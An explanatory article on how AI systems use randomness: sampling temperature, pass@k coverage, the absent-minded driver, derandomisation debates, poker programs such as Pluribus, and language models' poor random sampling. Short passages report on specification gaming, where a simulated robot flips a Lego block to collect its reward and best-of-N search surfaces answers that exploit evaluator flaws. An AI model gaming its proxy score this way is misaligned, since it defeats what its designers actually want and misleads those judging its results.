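# Randomness in AI search and decision-making: how systems use chance and how they exploit it

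## What randomness is for in search and decision-making

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems use chance on purpose. A poker program may choose at random between betting and folding, a learning robot may try random movements, and a chatbot draws each word of its answer from a list of likely ones. Alan Turing wrote as early as 1950 that it was probably wise to give a learning machine a random element. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) cites this remark in its study of when it is rational to decide by chance.

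These systems use chance in two ways. A system can draw an action at random and carry it out, in which case a bad draw can do real harm. It can also draw many possible answers, have them scored and keep only the best. A bad draw then wastes only the time spent producing and scoring it.

### Randomising the action

A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, and the agent chooses at random according to those probabilities. In *Randomized Strategies*, LaValle (2020) describes one of the simplest stochastic policies, in which the agent flips a fair coin and does *a* on heads and *b* on tails.

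Flipping a coin cannot improve a single decision with known costs. Suppose *a* costs 4 and *b* costs 10. Always choosing *a* costs 4, while choosing by a fair coin flip costs 7 on average, and no other weighting of the two averages less than 4. If the costs are equal, flipping the coin makes no difference. Icard shows that the argument also holds under uncertainty. An agent that can assign probabilities to the possible states of the world can compute an expected value for each action. The expected value of choosing randomly among actions is a weighted average of their expected values, so it can never exceed that of the best action.

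Any case for random action therefore has to rest on something this calculation leaves out. The obvious example is an opponent, who can exploit a deterministic policy every time after working it out. Game theorists call a plan that chooses among actions with set probabilities a mixed strategy. Another example is the need to learn. Icard describes a diner who knows one good dish at a restaurant. Ordering it every time is safe, but the diner will never find out whether something else on the menu is better. One influential rule is to pick each dish with a probability proportional to how good the diner expects it to be, so that the diner orders good dishes often but eventually tries unknown ones.

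A serious objection to the restaurant argument is that a diner with unlimited time to think could plan the best sequence of meals in advance, considering what they would learn from each order, and would not need to flip a coin. Icard accepts this, but replies that real agents cannot do the computation, so a random rule may well be their best option. He also argues that randomness can help an agent who reasons perfectly but has limited memory, because a random device can produce patterns of behaviour that no deterministic rule with the same memory can.

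### Seeds, temperature and the next word

Most programs get their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which produces random-looking numbers by a fixed calculation. A toy version takes the last number, multiplies it by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 1, it gives 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and so on. The starting number is called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.

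Researchers rely on this to make experiments repeatable. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, fixed the seed at 42 when they simulated 240 runs of coding agents, so that anyone with their code can regenerate the same results. The same property is a weakness when the numbers need to be unpredictable, because anyone who knows the calculation and the seed can work out every number in advance. Icard notes that whether a clock's second hand is on an odd or even second is random enough for some purposes, but cryptography needs numbers that practically no computing agent could predict.

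A language model is a stochastic policy in the sense above. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less varied. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Take a made-up model that has to continue "The soup was" and has only three words to choose from:

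| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 60% | 78% |
| cold | 30% | 20% |
| green | 10% | 2% |

At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the software squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divides each by their sum, 0.46. The likeliest word's probability rises from 0.6 to about 0.78, and the rarest word's falls from 0.1 to about 0.02. At temperature 0, the software takes the likeliest word each time. Above 1, the three probabilities move closer together. An answer consists of hundreds or thousands of such draws, and Jiang and colleagues point out that two answers to one programming question may differ by a variable name or by the entire method.

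### Candidates and the evaluator

This variety makes it worthwhile to ask the same model the same question many times. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes best-of-N as the simplest search method. This method draws N candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score. More elaborate methods use good candidates as starting points for new ones.

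All of them need an evaluator, which scores candidates or actions. The evaluator may be a test suite, a simulator, a second model that acts as judge, or the reward function in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). It produces a proxy score, a number that stands in for what the designers want but rarely measures it exactly.

School homework works the same way, with the mark serving as a proxy score for the learning a teacher wants. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who copies the right answers from another student and gets a better mark without learning the material. In AI, raising the proxy score in a way that does not achieve what the designers wanted is called reward hacking, or specification gaming, the term Krakovna and colleagues use. They describe a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego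 block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot collected the reward without stacking anything by turning the red block upside down, which put the bottom face on top.

### How quickly repeated attempts add up

Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, two of them both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so the probability of at least one success is

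1 − (1 − p)^k

This quantity is the coverage of k attempts, which much of the literature calls pass@k. With p = 1%, coverage is 1% for a single attempt, 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500. A batch of 100 attempts produces one success on average, but success isn't certain because some batches contain two or three successes and others contain none.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, define coverage as the fraction of a set of problems that at least one sample solves. Coverage can't be calculated by putting the average success rate into the formula, because models with the same average can have different coverage. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, its average is 50% and its coverage stays at 50% however many attempts it makes. A model with an even chance on each problem has the same average, but its coverage reaches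 99.9% in ten attempts. Real models fall in between. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, measured a small mathematics model that solved 70.1% of 500 problems on a single attempt, averaged over many samples, and 83.8% with eight attempts. The formula with a uniform p of 70.1% would have predicted more than 99.9% with eight attempts.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers estimate coverage from samples. Mark Chen and colleagues set out the usual method in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021): draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate the probability that a random k of the n include at least one correct sample. The samples must be separate attempts. Jiang and colleagues report that some current benchmark code instead treats the individual tests of one submission as attempts. A program that passes 4 of its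 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, even though it fails the task.

Coverage is also useful only if somebody can pick out the correct sample. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best of k samples. Without a reliable evaluator, the user may receive a wrong answer even when a correct one is among the 500 samples.

### The average of many draws and the best of many draws

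Which of two policies is better can depend on whether the goal is a high average or a high best result. Suppose one policy always scores 50, while another has a 10% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 0. The first averages 50 and the second averages 10. But if only the best of ten independent attempts counts, the second has a 65% chance of reaching 100, while the first still scores 50.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) compares that objective with the expected maximum of k draws, which for pass-or-fail tasks is coverage. In *Deep symbolic regression* (2019), Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues trained a network to find formulas that fit data. They needed only the best formula, but standard training improved the typical one. They called this mismatch the "expectation problem" and changed the objective so that training raised the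 scores of a top fraction of samples and ignored the rest.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues go further, training a model on a single scientific or engineering problem while it is trying to solve it. They accept a very low average reward as long as one attempt beats the best known solution. In their example, the record running time for a piece of graphics-chip code is 2,000 microseconds. Getting to 1,900 might take a breakthrough, but a reward based on running time would barely distinguish the two. Training for the average can also settle on safe solutions instead of risky ones that might set a record.

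Training a model to succeed at least once in several attempts can make each attempt less likely to succeed. When Barakat and colleagues trained their mathematics model to succeed at least once in eight attempts, that rate rose by 1.65 percentage points, but the single-attempt rate fell by 2.40. This can happen because the training concentrates on hard problems. It gives each problem a weight of k(1 − p)^(k−1), where k is the number of attempts and p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With eight attempts, the weight is about 7.5 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and less than a millionth for one it solves 90% of the time. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a change that helps with hard problems can damage performance on easy ones. This conflict arises only when the two kinds of problem require opposing changes to the parameters.

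Changing the temperature involves a similar trade-off but requires no training. In the soup example, the chance of getting "green" at least once in 20 draws is 88% at temperature 1 and 36% at temperature 0.5. If "green" is the right answer, temperature 1 is much better for a search but still poor for a single reply. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at temperature 0.2 with one attempt and at 0.8 with 100. *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) reports that the prompt and temperature that suited the Codex model best for one attempt lowered its pass@100 by 42.68 points.

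More randomness helps a search only up to a point, past which the extra variety is mostly nonsense. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) tests a range of temperatures on models that refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it word by word. For one model, raising the temperature increased the share of problems solved in at least one of five attempts from 45.7% to 59.6%, but lowered the share solved in a single attempt from 45.7% to 40.2%. At the highest temperature, the two figures were 13.7% and 4.3%.

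Some engineers think the field relies too heavily on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, calls the measure "exponentially forgiving". A twenty-sided die has a 5% chance of landing on a given number, but its pass@100 is 99.4%. People who use an agent do not usually run it a hundred times to get one success. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also describes a stricter measure, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three attempts in a row only 42% of the time. Brooker allows that pass@k is fair when tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no human is in the loop. Those conditions hold for much of automated search, where one valid solution is enough, but they fit a customer-service agent poorly.

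### Two kinds of surprise

A search that tries enough random candidates will eventually produce something its designers did not expect. This can be a good solution. Krakovna and colleagues cite Move 37, a pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts. It can also be an unwanted solution that scores well, like the upturned Lego block. The researchers place the two at opposite ends of one spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to tell them apart. Because the evaluator gives both high scores, a person has to compare each solution with what the designers meant.

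The evaluator can also give a low score to a good answer that the test's designers had not thought of. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic says its solution was better for the customer.

The coverage formula applies to loopholes as well as to correct answers. If each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an answer that exploits a flaw in the evaluator, a search of 1,000 draws has a 63% chance of finding one. Best-of-N will then return that answer if it outscores every legitimate candidate.

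## The absent-minded driver: when a random choice beats every fixed one

The averaging argument against random choice assumes that the agent chooses only once and that the world does not react to how it chooses. If the agent has two actions and takes the first with probability p, its expected payoff under these assumptions changes linearly with p, so no random mixture has a higher expected payoff than the better fixed choice.

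Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, constructed a problem in which the line bends.

### The driver and his two exits

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. He has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows he will forget, but he cannot leave himself a note.

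He has only two fixed plans. If he plans to exit, he takes the first exit and gets 0. If he plans to continue, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. Neither plan takes him home, because he would have to continue at the first exit and leave at the second.

Now suppose he lets chance decide afresh at each exit and continues with probability p. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

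4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

| Probability of continuing | Disastrous area | Home | Motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 33% | 22% | 44% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |

The payoff curve has slope 4 − 6p, so it peaks at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. A fair coin gives the driver a slightly better chance of getting home, but it also sends him to the disastrous area more often.

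### Where the averaging argument fails

The driver gains from chance only if he tosses a coin separately at each exit. If he tosses it once, in the bar, and follows the result all night, he gets 0 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 0.5, as the averaging argument implies. When he tosses at each exit, the same probability p applies to two decisions, so the payoff contains a p² term and its graph is a curve instead of a straight line.

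Piccione and Rubinstein show that fresh random draws can beat every fixed plan only if the agent may face the same situation twice without being able to tell the two occasions apart. Other kinds of forgetting, such as losing a fact learned earlier, are not enough. The two also show that whenever an agent is absent-minded in this sense, randomising is strictly better than any fixed plan for some payoffs. They credit the central step to a 1957 paper by Isbell.

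In an even simpler case, someone makes two identical copies of an agent, asks each to output 0 or 1, and pays a prize only if the answers differ. Because the copies run the same rule on the same information, any deterministic rule gives matching answers and always loses. If each copy flips its own fair coin, they win half the time.

In both cases, better information would help more than choosing at random. Copies labelled "one" and "two" could win every time, and a driver who could count exits would get 4 instead of an average of 4/3.

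### Second thoughts on the road

The driver's plan leads to what Piccione and Rubinstein call a paradox. Suppose he cannot randomise, has planned to continue, and reaches an exit. Under this plan he passes both exits, so he thinks it equally likely that this is the first or the second. Leaving now seems to be worth 2 on average, more than the 1 he will get by continuing. He has learned nothing unexpected and wants the same things as before, yet he now wants to abandon his plan. But if he would abandon it at any exit, he would have left at the first, so this must be the first exit and he should drive on.

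Randomising does not remove the inconsistency between the driver's plan and what he would choose at an exit. If he drives past each exit with probability p = 2/3, he reaches the second exit on two trips out of three, so when he arrives at an exit, he believes there is a 60% chance that it is the first. If he could then choose a new p for this exit and any later one, he would choose 1/3.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at an exit decides only what to do there and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he continues at the other exit with probability 2/3, as planned, leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, which also averages 1.6. He therefore has no reason to depart from the plan.

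Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, review the replies to their puzzle, most of which endorse leaving with probability 1/3. The economist Barton Lipman described another approach, in which the driver assumes that he will also follow at any later exit whatever rule he adopts now. The only stable rule is then to leave with probability 5/9, which earns about 1.19 when judged from the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein say they are still confused about the resolution. They also doubt that a theory of rational choice may simply assume that the driver has a random device, without which the best he can do is go on to the motel.

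### Agents without memory

Like the absent-minded driver, a robot that reacts only to its current sensor readings often can't tell different situations apart. *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* gives an example with two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one action earns a reward R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action loses R and leaves it where it is. The action rewarded in one state is penalized in the other. An agent that always takes the same action soon gets stuck and loses R every turn. An agent that flips a coin averages 0. An agent that alternates between the actions earns R every turn after at most one mistake, but it has to remember its last move.

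Icard describes a driver who passes 35 stop signs. At each one there is a 10% chance that a patrol officer is watching, and a ticket costs 20. Stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K, because the wear on the car compounds. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip three, for an expected cost of 27.1, but the driver has to keep count. A driver with no memory can expect to pay 28.1 by always stopping, 70 by never stopping, or 27.4 by skipping each sign with probability 10%. Randomising closes most of the small gap between the best fixed rule for such a driver and the best plan.

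The benefit is larger in another of Icard's examples. An agent watches a coin that lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, both equally likely at the start, and has to guess which. It can remember only its current guess. The best deterministic rule is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% forever after. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but after 500 it is hardly better than chance, because even the 99% coin has almost certainly landed tails by then. Under a random rule, the agent also switches to 90% on tails, but each time the coin later lands heads, the agent has about a 3% chance of switching back. This rule is right about 77% of the time however long the tosses continue.

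Icard doesn't claim that chance is better than memory: some of these agents could improve only by getting more of it.

### Does noise have power?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, took a much harder line in two blog posts from 2008. In *Worse Than Random* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he argues that adding randomness improves a method only if some step of the method was already doing worse than random. His example is a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. A program that tries 0-0-0-0 over and over will almost certainly never open it, while one that tries random combinations takes 160,000 attempts on average. But a programmer who sees why repetition is foolish can also write a program that tries each combination once, which takes about 80,000 attempts on average and never more than 160,000. The improvement came from knowing that the combination stays the same, and the random program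 uses only part of that knowledge.

He makes a similar point about noise in machine learning. Suppose a network sees 70 blue cards and 30 red ones and predicts blue with 90% confidence, because its training procedure overreacts to each card. Mixing random cards into the training data can lower its confidence to 70%. But the added cards can also hide a pattern in the original order, which the network could have learned if the programmer had corrected the procedure instead.

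Some proofs seem to contradict him. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, the second post, examines a method for combining yes-or-no predictions from several experts. The program starts by giving every expert the same weight and halves an expert's weight after each mistake. The deterministic version follows the side with more total weight, while the random version picks a side with probability proportional to its weight. If the best of n experts makes m mistakes, the deterministic version makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes, and the random version makes at most 1.39m + 2 ln n on average. With 16 experts and 10 mistakes by the best one, the limits are about 34 for the deterministic version and 19 for the random one.

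Yudkowsky replies that these are limits for the worst case. The proof in effect assumes an enemy who can foresee the deterministic program's predictions and choose data to defeat them, but who can't see the random program's coin tosses. If the enemy could see the tosses too, the random program would lose its better guarantee. Yudkowsky predicts that following the majority should do better on ordinary data, and a commenter who simulated experts with independent errors found that it did. The test is narrow, but it supports the point that a lower worst-case limit on mistakes does not mean fewer mistakes in practice.

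### Planning for the worst case

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in the comments. He accepted the averaging argument for any known distribution of inputs, but said that programmers rarely know the distribution and have only a vague idea of what a program will receive, yet want it to work anyway.

His first example drew the objection that his random method could give a wrong answer while the deterministic one could not. He replied with an example in which both methods always give the right answer. A string of 1,000 bits contains exactly 250 ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the program must find out which. A program that reads bits in a fixed order may need 251 looks, because someone who knows the order can put zeros wherever the program looks first. A program that reads positions at random has a 25% chance of finding a one each time, whatever the string,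 so it needs about four looks on average.

Yao's principle, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao proved in 1977, connects this result to the averaging argument. It applies to problems with finitely many inputs and algorithms, and it concerns the random algorithm that needs the fewest steps on average on its own worst input. The best deterministic algorithm needs the same average number of steps when the inputs come from the hardest probability distribution and the designer knows that distribution. A program can therefore do without random choices if its designer can rely on the input being random in a known way. In Aaronson's example, if someone picks the half at random and shuffles the ones within it, a fixed order that alternates between the halves also needs only three or four looks on average.

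An algorithm can receive bad inputs even when no adversary chooses them. Quicksort, a common sorting method, picks one item, separates the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeats the process on each group. A version that always picks the first item needs about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items that are already in order, and programs often receive sorted lists. Picking at random reduces the average to about 25 million, whatever order the items are in. A commenter in *Can noise have power?* (2014), a later discussion of the dispute, argued that we should expect such trouble. The worst input for a short program has a short description, because it can be described as the input on which that program runs slowest. If the world produces simple patterns more often than complicated ones, that input may not be rare.

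Yudkowsky answered that an environment with this much structure is probably worth studying, so that the program can exploit the structure. Aaronson agreed that removing randomness from algorithms is a worthwhile goal, but thought it an enormous assumption that the designer would know the distribution. Yudkowsky accepted randomising against a real adversary, as in cryptography or rock-paper-scissors. Random play gives a cleverer opponent nothing to predict, though it does not outwit them.

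### The price of doing without chance

Yudkowsky also allows for random methods when using all the available knowledge would take more computing than it saves. The size of that exception is uncertain. The averaging argument proves that some fixed set of choices does as well as the random ones, but it gives no way to find that set. One commenter gave the example of testing whether a number is prime. Fast random tests came first, and the commenter considered the later deterministic test too slow to use.

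Computer scientists frame the general question as whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are the same. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. BPP contains those that a program can solve in polynomial time by tossing coins, as long as it is very likely to be right on every input. Most researchers believe that the two classes are the same, but as Icard wrote in 2019, this had not been proved. Aaronson noted that it would be true if sufficiently good pseudo-random generators exist. Even then, a deterministic program might need the square of the random program's running time, which would turn a million steps into a trillion.

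Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, is a random method for exploration that takes little computation. The agent chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. To do this, it draws one plausible success rate for each option from its current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. Suppose a diner started with no opinion about two dishes, and has since enjoyed one on 8 of 10 visits and the other on 1 of 2. A diner using Thompson sampling would order the less familiar dish about 18% of the time. As evidence accumulates, the draws vary less and the diner settles on the better dish.

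Researchers are still trying to replace random sampling with calculation. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, describes its attempt to estimate how often a neural network gives a certain kind of output without running it on random inputs. Suppose a dangerous output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need around 10^18 runs to measure how often all three occur together. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation of its structure that would let a non-sampling method match sampling in accuracy and running time. It reports methods that do so for some simpler problems, but it has not proved the general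 claim and still has no formal definition of the kind of method it wants.

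## Poker programs and language models: choosing unpredictably

Yudkowsky argued that noise never improves a well-designed method, but he made an exception for real adversaries. To be unpredictable to an adversary, a program must find suitable probabilities for each action and then act at random with those probabilities. Programs for poker and similar games now do both well enough to beat professionals. Language models produce every word by a random draw, yet they often fail at one or both of these steps.

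### How often to bluff

Suppose two players have $100 in the pot and one round of betting left. The first player holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and the opponent can't tell which. The first player can check, which means betting nothing, and then the better hand takes the pot, or can bet $100. If the first player bets, the opponent either folds and gives up the pot, or calls by matching the bet.

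A call costs the opponent $100 if the bettor is strong and wins $200 if the bettor is bluffing. If a fraction q of bets are bluffs, calling is worth

200q − 100(1 − q) = 300q − 100

on average, while folding is worth 0. The two are equal when q = 1/3. If bluffs are rarer than that, the opponent should always fold, and if they are more common, the opponent should always call.

A bluff wins $100 when the opponent folds and loses $100 when the opponent calls. If the opponent calls with probability c, a bluff is worth 100 − 200c dollars on average. That equals 0, the value of checking a worthless hand, when c = 1/2.

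To make one bet in three a bluff, the bettor bets every unbeatable hand and half of the worthless ones. This does better than either fixed plan against an opponent who has worked out what the bettor is doing:

| Plan for worthless hands | Opponent's best reply | Bettor's average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | Always fold | $50 |
| Bluff half the time | Folding and calling do equally well | $75 |
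| Always bluff | Always call | $50 |

The averaging argument still holds for each hand. Against an opponent who calls half the time, bluffing with a worthless hand and checking it are both worth 0 on average, so choosing between them by coin toss gains nothing. The coin toss helps because an opponent would soon adjust to a bettor who always made the same choice.

Each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. The bettor bluffs just often enough that the opponent does equally well by calling or folding, and the opponent calls just often enough that the bettor does equally well by bluffing or not. These probabilities also depend on the bet size. For a $50 bet, one bet in four should be a bluff, and the opponent should call two times in three.

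Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain why this is useful in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players take turns in each seat, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

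In exchange for this safety, an equilibrium player gives up the chance to exploit a weak opponent's habits. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to pick each option a third of the time, which only ties on average even against someone who always plays rock. Switching to paper would win more, but the opponent could then switch to scissors. In poker, however, opponents make mistakes that lose money even to a player who ignores their habits.

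### Learning from regret

Texas hold'em has too many situations to solve this way by hand. According to Brown and Sandholm, every competitive hold'em program of the six years before 2019 used some variant of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). A program using CFR plays against copies of itself. It starts by choosing actions at random, then gradually shifts probability towards those that would have done better.

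Rock-paper-scissors shows the basic rule. Suppose a program plays rock and loses to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have tied, scoring 1 point more, and scissors would have won, scoring 2 points more. The program records these differences as regrets and chooses its next move in proportion to them, playing paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If it then plays scissors and loses to rock, it adds a regret of 1 for rock and 2 for paper. The totals are now 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

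Poker needs more bookkeeping, because a hand contains a series of decisions. In the version that Brown and Sandholm used, each round of learning goes like this:

1. The program picks one player to update and simulates a hand in which everyone follows their current strategy.
2. It returns to each of that player's decisions and calculates how the other available actions would have turned out. It can do so because it has the strategies of all the players.
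3. It does the same for the later decisions to which those other actions would have led.
4. It adds the difference between each action's result and the player's actual expected result to a running total, the action's counterfactual regret.
5. It makes actions with higher totals more likely, and starts again with another simulated hand.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of the strategies from all rounds converges to a Nash equilibrium. The strategy itself may keep swinging from round to round, as in the rock-paper-scissors example.

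Play in the early rounds is random, so it produces poor estimates that stay in the totals. After 100 rounds of ordinary CFR, the first round still has 1% of the weight. Brown and Sandholm reduced this to about 0.02% by giving each early round a weight equal to its number. In 95% of rounds, they also skipped actions with very bad totals.

### Pluribus at the table

Their program, Pluribus, plays six-player no-limit hold'em, where the guarantee for two players no longer applies. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the difficulty with a game in which several players each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but the players can be evenly spaced in infinitely many ways. If each player chooses a spot from a different arrangement, they will probably not end up evenly spaced. The researchers therefore aimed to beat strong humans instead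 of looking for an equilibrium.

Pluribus first computed a strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, without using any hands played by humans. This took eight days on a 64-core server and cost about $144 in rented computing at the time. To keep the task manageable, the program treated similar hands as identical and considered only one to 14 bet sizes at each decision.

During play, Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint in the first of the four betting rounds and then searches for a better strategy. Searching ahead is harder in poker than in chess, for a reason that rock-paper-scissors illustrates. If a player assumes that the opponent will choose equally among the three options, all three moves look equally good. A search might then settle on rock every time, and the opponent could switch to paper. Pluribus avoids this by letting each player continue in four ways where the search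 stops: the blueprint, and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. An unbalanced strategy does badly against at least one of these.

The program also has to avoid revealing its cards through its bets. If it bet only with its best hands, opponents would learn to fold to every bet. It therefore works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, balancing bluffs against bets with strong hands, and then acts on the hand it has.

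Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two kinds of match. In the first, 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million took turns playing one copy of the program, five at a time, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could study each other's habits, and they knew which player was Pluribus. They shared $50,000 according to their results.

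Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand. The big blind is the larger of two compulsory opening bets. If it were $100, the average win would be $4.80 per hand. Facebook, which took part in the project, estimated the winnings at about $5 a hand, or $1,000 an hour, if each chip were worth a dollar.

In the second match, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, who, according to Carnegie Mellon University, holds the record for World Poker Tour titles, each played 5,000 hands. The copies could not collude, because they did not adapt to anyone or have information about who was playing. Over their combined 10,000 hands, the two men lost an average of about 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

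Luck makes such results hard to interpret. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical correction that removes some of it, for example by crediting Pluribus with its average result over all the hands it might have held. This cut the variance by a factor of about nine, but the standard error in the first match was still 25, about half the win rate. The result was significant in the researchers' one-sided test of whether Pluribus was ahead (p = 0.028), but a conventional two-sided 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97. The second match gave somewhat stronger evidence (p = 0.014), although Ferguson's losses alone could plausibly have been due to bad luck.

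The program surprised professionals by often making donk bets, which means opening a betting round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call. Conventional wisdom treats this as a mistake. In another respect, its play matched conventional wisdom. During self-play, it gradually stopped entering hands by just matching the big blind, except from the seat that has already paid half of it.

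Smithsonian Magazine also mentions unusual bet sizes, and quotes Elias as saying of Pluribus, "Its major strength is its ability to use mixed strategies." He added that human players try to do the same, but most can't be perfectly random and consistent. His view is informed, but it can't be confirmed from the matches, because Pluribus also searched ahead and had a strategy for every hand. Brown and Sandholm say that measuring what each part contributed would have cost too much.

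### Hidden-information games after poker

Later programs have done well at games that hide much more than two cards per player. In Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces, a program called Ataraxos won 15 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, losing one and drawing four, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports superhuman play in Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board.

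Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained an agent to play Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden territory (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

The Generals.io agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning against itself, with a reward only for winning or losing. Brown and Sandholm had noted that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top players at first, but people then learned to defeat them, perhaps because such training does not guarantee an equilibrium. The Generals.io agent has so far held up well. In two months on a public ladder, where anyone could look for its weaknesses, it came first in all ten weekly rankings.

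### Language models and their favourite numbers

A game program calculates a probability for each action and then draws an action at random according to those probabilities. A language model's software draws words instead, and nothing ensures that it draws "heads" and "tails" equally often.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with 200 separate requests per task at temperature 1. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 in 78% of cases. When the range was 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of cases, and a coin flip came up heads 85% of the time. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of cases. Five models from other families also gave certain numbers disproportionately often, including 73, 47 and 53.

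Giving GPT-4o explicit probabilities did not help. When told to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it answered A all 200 times. When the researchers swapped the two figures, it switched to B. The model responded to which answer should be more likely, but always gave that answer instead of mixing the two.

Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem because the gaps in probability are too large. On some tasks the model's first choice was more than a million times as probable as its second. A 70/30 split would then require a temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tried temperatures up to 10 on models whose settings they could control. The results still failed their tests, and the models increasingly failed to produce a readable answer.

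The same GPT-4o can describe the right distribution when asked. Jang and colleagues measured the share of probability that would have to move for the model's distribution to match the target. That share averaged 3% over five tasks when the model wrote out the probabilities in one answer, but was between 43% and 52%, depending on the prompt's wording, when it drew one answer per request. The gap matters to researchers who use language models as simulated survey respondents. The team paired fictional people with opinion questions and gave GPT-4o each pair 50 times. For 57% of the pairs, its answer never changed.

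Newer models have the same problem. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for numbers from 15 named distributions, such as the bell-shaped normal distribution and the Poisson distribution for counts of random events. With 1,000 separate requests per distribution, ten of the 11 models failed the statistical test on all 15. When a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in a single answer, the best model passed 40% of the tests and the median pass rate was 7%, about one distribution in 15. A model can fail a test on 1,000 numbers because of a fairly small deviation, so these pass rates do not measure how far off the models were, but the favourite numbers suggest the deviations are often large.

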